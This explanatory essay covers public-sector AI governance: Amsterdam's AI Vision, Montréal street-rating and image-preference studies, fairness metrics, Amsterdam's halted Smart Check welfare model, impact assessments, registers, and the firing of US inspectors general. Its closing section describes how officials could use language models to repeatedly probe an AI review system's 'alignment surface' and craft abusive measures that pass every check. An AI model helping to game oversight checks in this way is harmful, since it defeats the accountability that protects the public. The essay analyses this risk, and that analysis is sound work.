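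When participants raised a difficult question, the city mostly left it open. One person in the north of Amsterdam argued that the city should apply AI unequally to different groups to make them more equal. The city answered that it will consider differences without losing sight of people's equal worth, which is almost Tada's phrase. It also promises to use AI justly, but leaves the meaning of "just" to a continuing public dialogue. This is defensible because a definition written in 2024 might fit later systems badly, and the city stresses that values are not laws, a checklist or a recipe. But an official who has to set a threshold next month will have to decide before the dialogue is finished.

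The commitment closest to an enforceable rule is that the city must justify every new AI application as consistent with the Vision. A councillor could ask to see that justification. The city has left concrete measures to a later AI agenda. Elsewhere it has set a much more specific rule, which makes violations easy to recognise. Its civil servants may not use free consumer versions of chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Generatieve A.I. en Amsterdam*.

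Amsterdam Alternative's *A human-centred promise, a structural blind spot* criticises the Vision for treating participation as shared power. Residents could discuss digital policy but gained no influence over the cloud services and models that the city rents from large companies. The article also calls for the city to define red lines in sensitive areas. This second criticism is stronger because the city could have named services that it would never automate, whereas a statement of values can't change who owns a data centre, and the article acknowledges that Amsterdam can't compete with multinationals in building large systems.

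The city can revise the Vision, and councillors can put pressure on it through the coalition agreement that follows each election. *Wees transparant over AI* (Bakker, Krom and Krijger, 2026) proposed a transparency amendment to the 2026–2030 agreement, citing AI's privacy risks and its use of energy, water and raw materials. The Vision had already promised to weigh AI's climate impact but did not indicate what level would be unacceptable.

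### A charter that comes up for review

In the London borough of Camden, a residents' panel worked out the principles of its Data Charter, which the council published in early 2022 and later reviewed. The charter covers the council's use of data in general, including for AI.

A panel with a fixed deadline must find words that most members accept, which pushes it towards general language, as in Tada. Readers of the finished charter can't tell which principles were easy to agree on and which were compromises. The charter's main advantage over a manifesto is the review, which gives residents who lost an argument or have seen a principle fail in practice another chance to change the text. The council still decides when to hold the review and what to do with the result.

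### Turning 600 descriptions of a street into four criteria

Rashid Mushkani, an urban planning researcher, worked with community organisations in Montréal for three years to find out what residents value in streets and public spaces. Cities already use software to score street photographs for qualities such as perceived safety, and the scores can influence where they spend money. In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani (2026) asks what a city may fairly conclude from such scores when residents disagree.

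The first study, Street Review, began with interviews of 28 people whom Mushkani recruited through the community organisations. They gave more than 600 descriptions of what makes a street inclusive or unwelcoming. He grouped these into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. He recorded which criterion each description went into so that others could later challenge the grouping.

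Twelve participants in three focus groups then judged 20 streets from photographs taken at 60 points. Each person scored the photographs alone, then each group discussed them and agreed on a score. In several cases people noticed different details during the discussion or changed their minds about what a criterion meant, so the group scores weren't simply averages of the individual ones. According to Mushkani's thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), participants agreed more on some easily visible qualities than on inclusivity, and discussion narrowed some of the differences without removing them.

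Mushkani then trained a model on 120 rated photographs to predict how residents would score other streets. It produces 28 scores for each image, one per criterion for each of six groups that participants identified with, plus four overall scores. On photographs held out of training, the model reached an R² of 0.89, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. He kept photographs of the same spot together when he divided the data, so the model couldn't do well just by recognising a place it had already seen. He then ran it on 45,000 street images to map the city.

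The model's high fit measures only how well it reproduces the ratings of twelve people. If each of them belonged to only one of the six groups, the groups averaged two members, and a map of how a group sees Montréal would rest on about two people's opinions. Photographs also rarely capture things like harassment and policing, which affect whether people feel welcome in a street. Mushkani accepts these limits and would not allow a city to use the maps for enforcement or for decisions about individuals.

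The ratings give a good reason not to combine the four criteria into a single score. Inclusivity was moderately correlated with accessibility (0.55) and aesthetics (0.54), but practicality and aesthetics were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). With a single score, the city would be deciding how much good signs count relative to greenery without telling anyone.

### When residents choose neither image

The second study looked at computer-generated pictures of public spaces, which planners can use to show residents possible designs. Over two years, people from 30 community organisations came up with 634 concepts, which they reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and diversity. Participants wrote 440 scene descriptions, and the image model Stable Diffusion XL produced pictures from these and from others that the researchers added. Eighteen people then compared the pictures in pairs, considering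 three of the criteria for each pair and choosing the better picture or a neutral option.

Mushkani used about 35,500 of these comparisons to tune the model with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the kind of picture people chose than the kind they rejected. The method needs one preferred picture from each pair, so he left out the neutral answers and let the majority of the three criteria decide. If someone preferred one picture for accessibility and comfort but the other for safety, the first picture was marked as preferred, and the training data left out the person's preference on safety.

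After the tuning, 25 residents made 2,100 new comparisons between pictures from the tuned model and the original.

- They preferred the tuned model in 700, or 33.3%.
- They preferred the original in 300, or 14.3%.
- They chose neutral in 1,100, or 52.4%.

A city could truthfully report that residents preferred the tuned model 70% of the time when they had a preference, or that they preferred it only a third of the time when neutral answers are counted. Mushkani thinks the result has to include the neutral answers. He sees a neutral choice as evidence that the comparison can't settle which picture is better on that criterion, perhaps because the picture lacks necessary context or because values conflict in a way that a choice between two pictures can't express. An official who leaves out those answers claims public support that residents didn't give.

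He admits that people may also choose neutral because they are tired, find the question unclear or don't care. The platform recorded how long each answer took, and he describes a statistical model for separating these causes but gives no estimates from it. He reports that neutral answers were more common when the two pictures looked alike, when the written description was vague or when the criterion depended on something outside the picture. The first pattern weakens his interpretation, because someone with firm views about benches may still be unable to choose between two nearly identical ones.

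Neutral answers also don't measure disagreement. If half the residents think visible police make a square safe and the other half think the opposite, their votes will split and hardly anyone will choose neutral. The study's pictures raised this problem, since requests for safe places could produce images with police or security guards, which change what safety means for people whom the police treat differently. A high neutral rate is a good reason not to present a picture as the public's choice, but it isn't enough to show that a value is undecided. A city would also need to know how the other votes split and which residents voted each way.

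### The value register and its keepers

Mushkani's value register is meant to preserve information that a single score leaves out. Each version lists its date, the body that adopted it and the date of its next review. Each criterion has a definition and one of three statuses: the city can measure it against an agreed benchmark, residents still contest it, or the type of evidence used can't show it. In a register for street photographs, accessibility might get the first status, inclusivity the second and freedom from harassment the third.

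A value's status limits what the city may do. If the value has an agreed benchmark, officials can combine its scores and use them to set budgets. For a contested value, they have to report each group's scores separately and publish the disagreement alongside them. A separate log records at least two positions, if there are two, with the evidence for each and any questions the discussion left unresolved. The register also lists forbidden uses and the rate of neutral answers that triggers a review.

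Standing groups of residents, which Mushkani calls deliberative cells, would keep the register. Before a project goes ahead, a cell checks whether any proposed criterion is contested, requires separate reporting where it is, and lists the forbidden uses. Once the system is running, the cell can recommend that the city pause it, revise it or commission it again, for instance if complaints cluster in a neighbourhood with few photographs, but it can't order a pause. A council committee authorises high-impact uses and approves any change in what a system is for.

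The cells therefore have more power over the text than over the system. A cell could list a use as forbidden and the committee could still approve it. As with a panel's report, the council should be able to overrule the cell, but only in a public vote.

Mushkani also wants cities to put the main rules in suppliers' contracts, including the forbidden uses, independent audits, logs and the conditions for a pause. This partly answers the objection that statements of values have no legal force, because a city can enforce a contract against a supplier. Contract terms don't protect residents from a city that ignores its own register. Tada and Amsterdam's Vision have the same weakness and don't come with contract terms.

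### What a small group can establish

All these exercises had few participants, many with some prior interest. Tada's 60 contributors came largely from organisations, and Mushkani relied on community partners to reach people with different experiences of public space. IEAI (2025), a brief from a Munich AI ethics institute that ran its own participatory process in Amsterdam, calls participation a fundamental right but says that determining residents' values accurately remains a challenge. This is so even though many techniques are available. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Deciding together on AI in the city with a new handbook* presents fifty methods for involving residents.

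It takes much more evidence to call a value in a register settled than to mark it as contested. A few people who explain why police in a picture make them feel less safe are enough to show that "safety" is contested. But if one resident in ten objects to a proposed benchmark, a random group of 12 would include no objectors 28% of the time, and a random group of 28 would include none about 5% of the time. Recruitment through organisations could raise or lower either figure. A cell could sensibly mark a value as contested after one good workshop, but it should consult a larger and more representative group, such as a panel drawn by lot, before it declares a value settled.

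A register that marks everything as contested would be useless too, and Mushkani warns of paralysis if a city has no way to negotiate. He also admits that his scheme needs a city willing to give up some authority and pay for the work, and that officials could fill in every form without listening to anyone. It is not yet clear whether cells would stay representative or cities would ever use the power to pause.

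The register also suits some systems better than others. A planner can show two groups' scores for the same street side by side and let the public debate them. A benefits office has to either check an application or leave it alone, and one threshold applies to everybody. Separate reporting is therefore not enough when an entry for a risk score is marked "contested", and the question should go to the council before the system starts.

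## How does a city turn stated values into requirements that can be checked?

Amsterdam's Vision on AI commits the city to using AI justly, but an inspector can't test a welfare risk score for justice until someone decides what to measure. Operationalising a value means turning it into a requirement precise enough to test. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, described how designers can do this in a 2013 chapter called *Translating Values into Design Requirements*.

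### From a value to a number

Van de Poel describes a hierarchy of three levels. Values are at the top. Below them are norms, the aims and limits that follow from a value, and at the bottom are design requirements that an engineer can build to and an inspector can measure. In his example of housing for laying hens, animal welfare is the value, enough living space is a norm, and a minimum floor area per hen is a requirement.

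Each level of the hierarchy makes the one above it more specific and gives the reason for the one below. A farmer provides the floor area for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of the hens' welfare. None of these steps is logically necessary. Someone who cares about hens may think the floor area is too small, or that perches matter more. Van de Poel sees this as a reason to write the hierarchy down, so that other people can see each judgement and dispute it.

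For a welfare risk score, the value could be equal treatment, and the norm could be that applicants who have done nothing wrong face the same chance of an investigation whatever their nationality. The requirement has to add a measure, the groups to compare, the largest gap the city will accept and a consequence, so that an auditor can apply it without having any opinion about equality. It might read: "Every six months, staff check a random sample of the applications that the model did not flag. If the share of sound applications that the model flagged differs between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants by more than two percentage points, the city suspends the score."

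But equal treatment also supports other norms. One is that a flag should be equally strong evidence against anyone. Another is that the model should be equally good at finding mistakes in every group, since an undetected mistake can turn into a debt. Each norm leads to a different requirement, and a model can meet some while failing the rest.

### Equal on two measures, unequal on a third

Suppose a model scores 500 applications from group X and 500 from group Y. Fifty applications in X and 25 in Y need correction. In each group, the model flags 80% of the applications that need correction, and half of its flags are correct.

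| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that need correction | 50 | 25 |
| Blameless applicants | 450 | 475 |
| People flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Share of mistakes found | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Share of blameless people flagged | 8.9% | 4.2% |

The first two percentages are alike for both groups. On the third, a blameless applicant in X is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in Y. A council rule that at most one in ten blameless applicants may be flagged wouldn't catch this difference, because both groups are below that limit.

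The gap doesn't come from careless engineering. Finding 80% of 50 mistakes gives 40 correct flags, and if only half of all flags are correct, there must be 40 wrong ones too. The same sum for Y gives 20. Let *e* be the share of applications that need correction, *r* the share of those that the model finds, and *c* the share of its flags that are correct. Then:

share of blameless people flagged = *e* / (1 − *e*) × *r* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

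If *r* and *c* are the same in both groups but *e* differs, the result must differ too, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

The city could equalise the third measure, the share of blameless people flagged, by raising the threshold for flagging people in group X. Say the model then flags 46 people in X, 27 correctly and 19 wrongly. X's share falls to 4.2%, but the model now finds only 54% of the mistakes in X, and 13 more people there may run up debts. Alternatively, the city could investigate 22 more people in Y at random, nearly all of them blameless, which raises Y's share to about 8.8% but helps nobody in X. Both changes use a person's group to decide whether to investigate them, which may break discrimination law.

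Some definitions of fairness don't compare groups' error rates. *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes Helwegen's method, which tests whether a model would give the same result if someone's non-Western background were switched for a Western one. A model could pass this test and still produce the gap in the table.

### De Fine Licht's procedure

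Choosing between these definitions is a value judgment, so a city needs a fair way to do it. Karl de Fine Licht's *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (2025) offers a procedure with eight steps in three phases.

1. The institution defines each value and attaches a measure to it. It then works out whether the conflict is between technical criteria, such as accuracy and ease of explanation, or between fundamental values, such as efficiency and legality.
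2. It eliminates systems that are clearly worse than others and looks for a technical fix for what remains.
3. The people affected deliberate in public, on reasons that everyone could accept, and then vote. The institution sets up appeals and regular reviews, and some body enforces the process.

The second phase uses three rules from decision theory. The dominance principle eliminates a system that is worse than another on at least one count and better on none. For vague terms such as "transparency", a second rule eliminates a system that does worse than another under every plausible meaning of the term. The third eliminates any system that is clearly worse than another, even if nobody can rank the rest.

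De Fine Licht tries this on a tool that the Swedish Public Employment Service used to sort jobseekers by how close they were to finding work. The tool's neural network, whose reasoning is hard to follow, was right 68% of the time, against 66% for a simpler model that staff could understand. The rules didn't settle which was better. The agency had also tested a more elaborate interpretable model that was right 74% of the time. Because that model was both more accurate and easier to understand than the neural network, the neural network should have been eliminated. De Fine Licht suggests that the agency might still have good reasons to prefer the neural network, because the government had told agencies to adopt AI and simple models may not qualify. That is a weak reason, since an instruction to use a certain kind of tool is not a value that the tool serves.

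On fairness, he accepts that the mathematics rules out a technical answer and leaves the conflict to deliberation. In the example of groups X and Y, a city would have three options: one threshold for everyone, a stricter one for X, or extra random investigations in Y. The last option harms about 22 people and helps nobody, so a good procedure ought to reject it immediately. The dominance principle will reject it only if the city hasn't listed equality between groups as a good in itself, because otherwise the option scores better on that count. Much therefore depends on what officials write down in the first step, but the public doesn't join until the fifth. A city that uses the procedure should involve applicants from the start.

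That leaves the single threshold and the stricter one for X. In *AI in Public Decision-Making* (2025), de Fine Licht and Folland argue that preventing a harm counts for more than providing a benefit of the same size, so a welfare office should avoid wrongly taking away benefits before it looks for small gains in efficiency. This is an argument against a city that only wants to save money, but it doesn't decide between the two thresholds, because one leads to more needless investigations and the other to more debts, and both are harms. That choice has to be made by vote, and some people in X may well vote for more investigations.

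The questions de Fine Licht lists for the Swedish committee cover which model to use and how to run it, so a city would have to add the option of using no model. The city also can't count on the procedure to win people over. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which summarises a study of benefit recipients, a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

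### Amsterdam builds Smart Check

Between 2019 and 2023 Amsterdam followed many of these steps with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined the project with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and published the results in June 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints the main article. The city gave the reporters the model, but privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the method and notes that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

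Ordinarily, a caseworker reads each application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. Smart Check was to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found something, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people in debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main purpose, because people who receive too much have to repay the excess.

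The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on records of 3,400 past investigations, which could contain the investigators' prejudices. The records also gave a distorted picture of the public, because more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

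The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member body of welfare recipients and advocates, objected. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, the city used fewer variables and dropped those that might introduce bias, including age. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later credited the council with "valuable input", which is true of the variables but leaves out that the council wanted the project to end.

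### The first bias and its correction

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of past applications. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The figures for the original model show that its fairness depends heavily on how fairness is defined.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
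| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the second measure and against non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third, false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the second was mainly about efficiency. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the third measure divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. Non-Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage of about 30% by the third measure and about 70% by the fourth, which is the one a blameless applicant would look at.

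By the city's own measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city had also checked its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants' cases that had deserved investigation and more to those that hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The model therefore learned a weaker link between mistakes and the circumstances that non-Western applicants tended to share. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

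The correction worsened some disparities that the city's chosen measure didn't capture. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, a group the city had not analysed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, warned officials that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes.

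### The pilot

City councillors heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city planned to start using it on real applicants. Nobody asked them to vote on it, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said that the council was "being informed".

The pilot lasted about three months that spring and summer, though sources disagree on the exact dates, and screened nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and that its flags were hardly any more likely to be right. The threshold was probably too low, because the developers had trained the model on records in which more than half the cases looked suspicious. A higher threshold could have fixed that. It was harder to explain why the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

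In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderperson for social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, or roughly €330 per application in the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked another 12 months to improve the model, but admitted that the city couldn't say definitely that the model wasn't discriminating.

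### Did the safeguards work, or was the aim wrong?

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* credits Amsterdam with following every piece of advice in the responsible-AI playbook, yet most of the city's safeguards did not stop the model. The reviewers cleared it and the reweighted version passed its bias test, so the problems came to light only when real applicants faced investigations. One could say the safeguards worked, because the city measured the bias, published the project, and stopped it before the system could affect many more people. But the useful safeguards were the live measurements and a politician willing to act on them.

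The new evidence of bias was also thin. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one man in ten. A 22% gap would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged one man in five, that figure would fall to about 3%. De Koning's request for more time was statistically reasonable, but every extra month of data would have come from people under suspicion. A city should decide in advance how many cases it needs and what gap will end the trial, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Amsterdam had done so.

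Critics think the aim was wrong from the start. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had opposed the pilot partly because of possible discrimination, and de Zwart called the whole project "fundamentally a bad idea". Amnesty International (2023) considers it almost impossible to develop algorithmic systems without bias. Hilde Weerts, an algorithmic fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

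In a letter to Amsterdam's court of audit that October, the city executive opposed any general ban, writing that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). It has since introduced a tool that picks out requests qualifying for municipal tax relief, according to *Discharge advice tool* in the Algorithm Register. Such a tool can also make mistakes, but it selects people for help rather than suspicion.

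Needless investigations continued after the city stopped using Smart Check. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds this the difficult part of the decision. De Fine Licht and Folland would give his point some weight, since they hold that a harm counts for less against an action if it would have happened anyway. On that view, the model should be compared with the caseworkers, and it did worse because it flagged more people without choosing them better.

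The decision to stop was therefore right whichever reading one accepts. But the critics' objection doesn't depend on the pilot, and a more accurate model wouldn't have resolved it. The council should have decided whether to score everyone who asks for help, when about 3% of them commit fraud, before the city considered which error rate to equalise.

### Impact assessments

Van de Poel's hierarchy is only a way of thinking, so a city needs procedures that require someone to use it. The Dutch human rights and algorithms impact assessment (IAMA, from its Dutch initials) is a questionnaire that Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021. A team that usually includes lawyers, data scientists and the officials who will use the system works through it. They first discuss why they want the algorithm and which public values are at stake, then the data and the model, and then how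 staff will use the results. Finally, they assess which fundamental rights the algorithm affects and whether the aim justifies the intrusion.

Amsterdam completed one of these assessments for Smart Check, along with a data protection assessment and several others, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. The project passed, though the Participation Council had judged it disproportionate. The assessment has no pass mark, and the team that wants the system usually answers the questions. It also relies on predictions, and a team can report only the effects it has thought to examine. Amsterdam hadn't looked at applicants with children.

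Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to carry out a similar assessment before they first use most listed high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed this duty along with the other rules for those systems. Under the text adopted in 2024, the body must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system will affect, the specific risks to them, how people will supervise the system, and what will happen if those risks occur, including how people can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

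The Article 27 assessment is stronger than a voluntary questionnaire because an outside authority at least receives an answer. But Article 27 doesn't set a level of risk at which the body must abandon its plan, and it doesn't require the body to consult the people affected. A city could correctly state that its score "may wrongly flag blameless applicants in group X more often" and go ahead. For an auditor to use the assessment, it would need to state the largest acceptable gap in wrongful flags between groups, and the body would need to measure that gap again after launch.

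### Purchase clauses

A city that buys a system can put its requirements into the contract. Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems, and the EU's voluntary model clauses for public buyers of AI later built on them. Such clauses can require a supplier to document its data, explain how the system reaches its results and allow audits.

However, a clause is useful only if it defines its terms well. If the contract for the model that scored groups X and Y says only that the system "must not discriminate", the supplier can claim compliance by citing equal detection and equally reliable flags, the city can claim a breach by citing 8.9% and 4.2%, and both would be right. The clause should name the measure, the groups, the permitted gap, who runs the test and whether the city may withhold payment until the supplier corrects a failure.

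A precise clause has no effect if the purchasing department leaves it out, and Amsterdam's civil servants said some departments did. A small town buying a chatbot subscription from a large technology company may have to accept the company's standard terms. Amsterdam's own teams built Smart Check, so no supplier's contract applied to the model. A city that builds its own systems needs an internal rule with the same content, and somebody outside the project to enforce it.

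### Algorithm registers

An algorithm register lets outsiders compare a city's promises with its systems. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first municipal ones in September 2020. The philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them for helping to make AI an ordinary public utility, but Cath and Jansen (2021) replied in *Dutch Comfort* that the danger lay in making AI seem ordinary. By their count, the two registers held eight entries, mostly for uncontroversial systems such as library chatbots and parking control. Participation was voluntary, and neither register covered welfare, policing, or the systems that the police or private companies ran in the same streets. During 2021, two entries disappeared from Amsterdam's front page without explanation, including one on gait recognition to check that people kept their distance during the pandemic.

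Cath and Jansen's larger complaint is that a list of harmless systems makes AI look normal and leaves out the question of whether a city should use it. They also doubted that registers would ever include the most sensitive systems. They were too pessimistic about this, because in spring 2023 Amsterdam entered Smart Check, a welfare-fraud model, in the national register before the city had finished the pilot.

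The city last changed the register entry in September 2025 and marks the system "out of use", but the text still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer to almost all groups. The pilot contradicted the first claim and undermined the second. A resident who relied on the entry would not learn that the trial had failed or why. Elsewhere in the register, the Municipality of Amsterdam lists a face-comparison algorithm as "impactful" and in use, but the impact assessment field is empty.

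The national register's coverage has been poor too. In 2024 the Court of Audit found about 5% of the central government's AI systems in it. Parliament has pressed ministries to add more, and Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2025) is one minister's reply to a motion asking every ministry for a plan to register "impactful" algorithms as well as high-risk ones. Publication still isn't compulsory in every case. In November 2025 the junior interior minister, Van Marum, told the House that his ministry "encourages" it. His letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), allows agencies to withhold a fraud model, or some of its indicators, if fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection and the agency can justify the exception. The concern is genuine, but it applies most to the systems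 that Cath and Jansen worried about. A city could keep the indicators secret and still publish the error rates for each group, which would be of little help to a fraudster.

A register also helps only people who think to look in it. The House had asked the government to tell citizens whenever an automated risk selection had led to a decision about them. Van Marum agreed that if a score triggers a check and a decision follows, the decision must mention the score. He warned that some agencies would find this very hard, or impossible to do in full. He refused the House's request to design the notices together with the data protection authority, because the authority would then have to supervise rules it had helped write. The duty also applies only when there is a decision. If a score wrongly flags a welfare recipient and investigators clear her without changing her benefit, she may never receive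 a decision, so nobody would have to tell her that she was flagged.

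## What happens to oversight when a hostile government takes office?

Impact assessments, purchase clauses and registers work best when a government wants to keep its promises, or at least fears being caught. A hostile government wants to escape oversight. It can openly dismiss its overseers, cut their budgets, narrow their mandates or ignore their reports. It can also leave them in place and learn to do harm without failing any of their checks. Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that AI makes this second approach easier.

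### Seventeen emails

Inspectors general look for fraud, waste and misconduct inside US federal agencies. TIGTA, which audited AI at the IRS, is an inspector general's office. On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two cabinet agencies. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that each received the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, a summary of the lawsuit that followed.

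The law lets a president dismiss an inspector general, but he must give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason in each case. Eight of the 17 inspectors general Trump fired sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). To be reinstated, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later remedy such as back pay can't put right. Trump could have notified Congress and lawfully removed them a month later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes Reyes's conclusion that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm".

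Reyes considered the inspectors' own loss, but Congress also lost the month that the notice period gives it to question the president while an inspector is still in office. By the time she ruled, Trump had nominated successors at four of the eight agencies.

Reyes postponed the rest of the case until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ruled for the president in June 2026. That case concerned limits on the reasons for a dismissal, while the inspectors rely on a duty to give notice and explain, so the ruling may not settle their claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the claim as ongoing. If the inspectors win, they can expect back pay and a declaration that the dismissals were unlawful, but probably not their old jobs.

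The effect on oversight of government AI is hard to measure, because nobody can know how many audits the dismissed inspectors would have opened. Their offices kept working, and TIGTA published critical audits of the IRS's AI in June and September 2026. But inspectors who saw 17 colleagues fired by email have a reason to pick safer subjects.

### Protection for people inside

The staff who run a system are often the first to know that it is failing. In the Netherlands, an adviser urged compensation for the childcare families in 2017. In the United States, the Office of Special Counsel protects federal employees who report wrongdoing. Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025, although the law allowed dismissal only for cause. A judge reinstated Dellinger, but Roll Call's *Appeals court allows Trump removal of Hampton Dellinger* (2025) reports that an appeals court then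 let the president remove him while the case continued.

Federal employees who think their dismissal was unlawful can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld Trump's dismissal of one of the board's members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025). The following March the board ruled against two dismissed immigration judges. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* quotes the board's finding that nobody, including Congress, may restrict the president's power of removal. Employees who challenge the president must now appeal to a board whose members he can remove, though the member's dismissal may not have influenced the March ruling.

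### Audit institutions under pressure

National audit institutions usually have stronger legal protection than American inspectors general. However, OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) cites a 2023 global survey in which the independence of audit institutions had declined for the third survey in a row. Laws have improved in many countries, but governments still restrict budgets, withhold information and interfere in other ways.

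Informal factors, such as trust and good working relationships, made up 58% of the main factors that the audit institutions said strengthened their independence. That percentage counts the auditors' answers and doesn't measure how much protection each factor gives.

OECD/IDI also found that attempts to weaken an audit institution often follow efforts to damage its credibility. If voters believe the auditors are partisan, a government risks less public backlash by cutting their budget. The report therefore advises auditors to protect their reputation with timely, high-quality work and an open process for choosing what to audit. It also recommends that parliaments appoint audit heads on merit, protect them from dismissal and set clear procedures for handling audit reports.

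A good reputation offers less protection against a leader who doesn't mind bad publicity. A federal judge publicly found that Trump had broken the law by firing inspectors general, but they did not return to their jobs. Between 2018 and 2025, an international mechanism for defending audit institutions handled 18 cases. More institutions were probably under threat, since auditors who fear their government may not ask for help.

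### A government that passes every check

Peterson is concerned with abuse that breaks no obvious rule. In his model, a country first sets safeguards that change slowly, such as laws, staffing and limits on access. Institutions then adopt AI under pressure to save money. Finally, a new executive, autocratic with probability *δ* and democratic otherwise, inherits both the safeguards and the AI systems.

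The law clearly allows some government actions and clearly forbids others, but many fall in between. An AI system that reviews such actions can only estimate whether each one complies, so officials need a procedure for using that estimate to decide whether the action passes or is flagged for delay, revision or blocking. Peterson calls the line between passing and flagged actions the "alignment surface".

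An honest government wants a stable line between what a review flags and what it passes, so that similar cases get the same treatment and auditors can trace each decision. But a stable line is also easier for insiders to learn. They can draft a measure, see whether the review flags it, rewrite it and try again. An abusive minister in a traditional bureaucracy has to win over many officials, any of whom might refuse or call a journalist, while a language model will write as many versions and justifications as he wants.

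In the benefits example, the council's limit of one in ten lets the city wrongly flag 95 sound applications. A hostile mayor's staff could test selection rules until they found one that put nearly all 95 wrong flags on applications from a neighbourhood that had voted against him. An auditor who checked only the council's limit would report that the city had complied. Peterson thinks the danger is greater with language models than with a narrow tool such as a risk score, since governments can use language models for many kinds of task.

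Repeated attempts add up quickly. If each attempt has one chance in 200 of success and officials try ten versions at each of five decision points, they have a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. With 50 decision points, the chance is 92%. Peterson summarises this search in a simpler formula:

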